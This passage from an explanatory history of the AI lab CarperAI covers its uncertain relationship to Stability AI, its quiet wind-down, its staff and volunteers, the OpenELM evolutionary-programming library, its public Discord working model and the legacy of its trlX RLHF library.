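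"Subsidiary" is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it normally means a company owned by another company, yet CarperAI's Hugging Face page is labeled "non-profit". Neither term is good evidence of the lab's legal form. Habib ran a partner company and may have used the word loosely, and organizations on Hugging Face choose their own labels. Stability AI also described its relationship to CarperAI inconsistently. When it announced StableVicuna, it thanked "Jonathan from CarperAI" among its "open-source contributors", as though he worked somewhere else, but three months later it referred to "its CarperAI lab".

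In practice, Stability AI probably had the most power over the lab by late 2022. Mostaque admitted that the company had "a lot of control" over who got graphics processors, which he compared to "the spice", the scarce resource in *Dune*. He said that no single organization should keep such control. But while Stability AI had it, the company could decide whether a 70-billion-parameter model went ahead, whatever CarperAI wrote about its parent organization.

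### How the arrangement ended

Castricato left Stability AI in summer 2023 and went back to EleutherAI. It is unclear whether he left before or after the release of Stable Beluga. He told Interconnects that he missed "the days of being an engineer", when he could get up, write code, eat a little and go to sleep. By early 2024 he was also starting a company, Synth Labs, to make synthetic data for alignment.

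CarperAI continued for a while without him. In September 2023 it updated an image model on Hugging Face, apparently a version of Stable Diffusion tuned to people's preferences in images, and the paper on trlX came out that December. Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024 after investors had pressed him for months to leave, according to Fortune. No evidence links his departure to the end of CarperAI, which had shown few signs of activity since the previous autumn.

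Neither Stability AI nor CarperAI seems to have announced that the lab was closing. The last recorded change to any of CarperAI's models on Hugging Face was an update to a code-writing model on 3 December 2024. The three demonstrations on its page there, including the one for StableVicuna, no longer run.

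## Who were the early members, and how did the lab work?

About eight months after it began, CarperAI had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers, by EleutherAI's count. It recruited on a public chat server and published its code, as EleutherAI did, but it also did confidential work for companies and had a sizable full-time staff, which EleutherAI lacked at that time.

### The people on record

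CarperAI seems never to have published a staff list, so the names here come from papers and software credits. In the first version of the storytelling paper, from October 2022, Castricato, Havrilla and Shahbuland Matiana each listed CarperAI alongside a university (Brown, Georgia Tech and Waterloo, respectively). Matiana had also been first author of the CARP paper. Another co-author, Michael Pieler, listed EleutherAI, so the group distinguished between the two, though loosely. Phang and colleagues' workshop paper on EleutherAI, from the same autumn, listed Castricato under EleutherAI and Brown but not CarperAI.

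CarperAI's June 2023 credits for trlX also include Maksym Zhuravinskyi, Duy Phung, Aman Tiwari and Jonathan Tow. Tow is probably the "Jonathan from CarperAI" whom Stability AI had thanked that April. In Havrilla and colleagues' paper on trlX, published that December, Matiana is no longer listed, and Stella Biderman and Quentin Anthony have been added. Biderman had stayed with EleutherAI throughout, so authorship doesn't show that someone was a member of CarperAI, let alone an employee.

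Herbie Bradley, a doctoral student at Cambridge, led OpenELM, the lab's second early library. On his homepage, Bradley writes that he was a researcher at both EleutherAI and CarperAI in 2022 and 2023 and supervised the team of volunteers who designed and built OpenELM. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, reproduces the library's citation file in *openelm*. The file lists nine people, with Bradley first. Two appear only under their usernames, "reciprocated" and "dmayhem93".

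| Document | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling paper (those who signed as CarperAI) | October 2022 | Castricato, Havrilla, Matiana |
| OpenELM citation file | January 2023 | Bradley, Honglu Fan, Francisco Carvalho, Matthew Fisher, Castricato, Shivanshu Purohit, Joel Lehman, two usernames |
| trlX credits | June 2023 | Castricato, Havrilla, Matiana, Phung, Tiwari, Tow, Zhuravinskyi |
| trlX paper | December 2023 | Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi, Phung, Tiwari, Tow, Biderman, Anthony, Castricato |

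Many more people worked on trlX than these lists suggest. Ecosyste.ms counts 57 accounts that changed its code, although a few belong to the same person, one is a bot, and more than half made only one change. Tow and "reciprocated" were the most active, together making 105 of the 337 changes. The lab had started from a copy of Leandro von Werra's library TRL, and the copy probably included TRL's history, which would explain why he ranks third even if he never worked for CarperAI.

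Few of these documents distinguish paid from unpaid work. Castricato has said he worked at Stability AI, and Bradley calls his team volunteers. For most of the others, the credits show only that they contributed.

### How many were paid?

EleutherAI's figure of 13 full-time members dates from around the turn of 2023. In the Interconnects interview a year later, Nathan Lambert recalled a smaller group. He said CarperAI "probably had like five plus full time employees" working on RLHF, and Castricato didn't correct him.

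The two figures are compatible, since "five plus" is a minimum and Lambert counted only people who worked on RLHF. OpenELM and the lab's code models needed people too. EleutherAI's count is better for the lab as a whole because it is specific and dates from the time. But EleutherAI called the people it counted "full-time", which is not quite the same as "employed", and did not say who paid them.

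CarperAI's Hugging Face page lists 49 team members, close to EleutherAI's combined total of at least 53. It doesn't separate staff from volunteers either.

### What OpenELM does

CarperAI's paper *OpenELM* describes software of the same name that uses a language model to evolve programs or texts. The software has little to do with human feedback. One of its test problems is Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional robots cross rough terrain. The user supplies a short Python program that builds a robot, and the language model rewrites it. OpenELM runs the new version in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, and scores the robot. The model then rewrites the more successful programs, and the cycle repeats.

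The main algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best result of each kind instead of a single winner. If it sorted robots by height, for example, it would keep the best short robot even if every tall one scored higher. This gives the search more starting points and leaves the user with a varied collection.

Evolutionary programs traditionally make random changes, which usually break computer code. A model trained on code can suggest changes that make sense. OpenAI researchers presented this idea in June 2022, and CarperAI's *ELM* began as an attempt to replicate their paper. Lehman, the paper's first author, was credited on OpenELM. CarperAI also trained models specifically to edit code and published a dataset of 10.7 million code changes from GitHub.

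The original plan included reinforcement learning, with PPO as the third and last stage. An early release of *Evolution Through Large Models* on PyPI, Python's public package index, described that stage as unfinished, and the later instructions don't mention it. Instead, the team added a way to evolve poems, with a language model judging their quality and variety. This was close to Castricato's starting point, a model that judges stories.

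### A lab on a public server

CarperAI adopted EleutherAI's way of working, which Phang and colleagues described in detail. Anyone could join EleutherAI's Discord server. There was no formal membership, so people were members if they considered themselves members. Almost all channels were public, including those where people planned and ran projects.

A project usually began with one person running a few experiments. If these went well, that person recruited volunteers on the server and could then ask for a share of EleutherAI's graphics processors. A larger project might also get its own channel, where passers-by could follow the work and sometimes help fix a problem. Members rarely used video calls, so newcomers could catch up by searching a project's written history.

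Other open groups were more private. BigScience used an invitation-only Slack, and LAION did much of its research on a second, closed Discord server before showing it to the public.

CarperAI adopted at least part of this. In its October 2022 announcement, it invited anyone interested in joining to its Discord server. The OpenELM team put its full research proposal and milestones online. At first the team met every Friday at 20:00 UTC on EleutherAI's server, and CarperAI later directed contributors to an OpenELM channel on its own server. Outsiders could also propose changes to the code. Ecosyste.ms records 114 proposals for OpenELM from 17 accounts, and the team accepted 99 of the proposals.

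CarperAI doesn't seem to have explained how volunteers got computing time, whether a newcomer could start a project, or how many of its channels were public, so these details have to be inferred from how EleutherAI worked. CarperAI's membership was probably more clearly defined than EleutherAI's, at least for full-time staff.

### Did the model work?

Phang and colleagues thought working in public made research faster. Members took discussions seriously because an idea could quickly become an experiment. The informal tone also encouraged them to talk about failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish. Some newcomers with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

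This description comes from insiders, including Castricato and Bradley, who didn't say how many newcomers succeeded or gave up. OpenELM partly supports it, because a team of supervised volunteers did produce a working library. But four accounts made 97 of the library's 108 code changes, so a small core did most of the work even there.

Phang and colleagues also acknowledged drawbacks. Besides the volunteers who drifted away, they worried that other researchers might take ideas from the public channels and publish them without credit, or that a company with more hardware might finish the experiments first. EleutherAI accepted this risk, though it sometimes cited its own tweets to show that it had the ideas first. It also could not check every conversation for information that might be dangerous to spread.

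Hiring full-time staff helped with the first of these problems, since a lab can assign them the dull work and have them coordinate the volunteers, but it doesn't stop others from taking ideas. When CarperAI announced its open InstructGPT, Forrester analyst Will McKeon-White told TechTarget that people working on a passion project are effective because language models take so much time, but that open-source projects need oversight and administration.

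EleutherAI later hired staff as well. It says it now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. CarperAI, by contrast, had about three volunteers for every full-time member. EleutherAI still works mainly on its public Discord, where it makes little distinction between employees and volunteers. But it asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe, which suggests it relies less on newcomers than it once did.

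### How open was it?

Some of CarperAI's work wasn't visible on Discord. Lambert said that its staff also worked "for private industry", and that he wouldn't ask about this because it was all under non-disclosure agreements. Castricato didn't dispute this. Neither named a client, and it is unclear how much time the lab spent on such work or whether any of it was used in trlX. Such agreements are common in industry, but confidential research was a departure from EleutherAI's practice of keeping only a few channels private, for administration and moderation.

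Some of the published research was also hard to check because the story critiques used to train CARP were private. In the first version of the storytelling paper, Castricato and colleagues wrote that their retrained CARP models were available online, but the word "redacted" appeared in place of the web address. This was probably left over from anonymous peer review rather than a decision to withhold the models.

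Castricato told Interconnects that trlX's GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, "exploded" after ChatGPT came out. Anyone could use the library, but it was a poor fit for the hobbyists among its new users.

PPO was part of the difficulty. To get good results, Castricato advised starting as many training runs as possible, perhaps 300, and stopping 99 percent of them early. The first three or four updates usually show whether a run is worth continuing. The three remaining runs might produce a good model within a day or two. Someone with a single graphics card can't work this way, and Castricato thought PPO made no sense for most hobbyists.

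In 2023 a method that suited them better became available, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or generating new text during training. Castricato said it got "most of the way there" for a small fraction of the compute.

He believed that ILQL, the offline method in trlX, could have had the same success. "It was just a timing thing," he said, arguing that if ILQL had appeared a week after ChatGPT, everyone would have used it instead of DPO. But he admitted that ILQL was more complicated and had some stability problems. These drawbacks probably mattered as well as the timing, since trlX already included ILQL when the newcomers arrived.

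Castricato did help beginners indirectly. Lambert wrote an introduction to RLHF for Hugging Face around that time, and he recalled that much of its information came from Castricato.

### What remains

CarperAI's code is still public, but nobody seems to maintain it. According to Ecosyste.ms, trlX was last changed on 8 January 2024. It has about 4,600 stars and 99 open issues (bug reports and questions from users). In the most recent year that Ecosyste.ms covers, six people posted seven new issues, and nobody replied. trlX is now much like TRL was when Castricato first tried it and found it abandoned, while Hugging Face has kept TRL going. OpenELM hasn't changed in more than two years either.

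*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes trlX among 14 representative frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. The survey found that trlX covers all four tasks it lists for updating a model, such as keeping training stable and recovering from crashes. It found nothing in trlX for managing rewards, whereas TRL has tools for automatic checks, such as running a model's code against tests.

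In June 2026, CarperAI's Hugging Face page still showed roughly 1,000 recent downloads each for StableVicuna and the lab's largest code-editing model.
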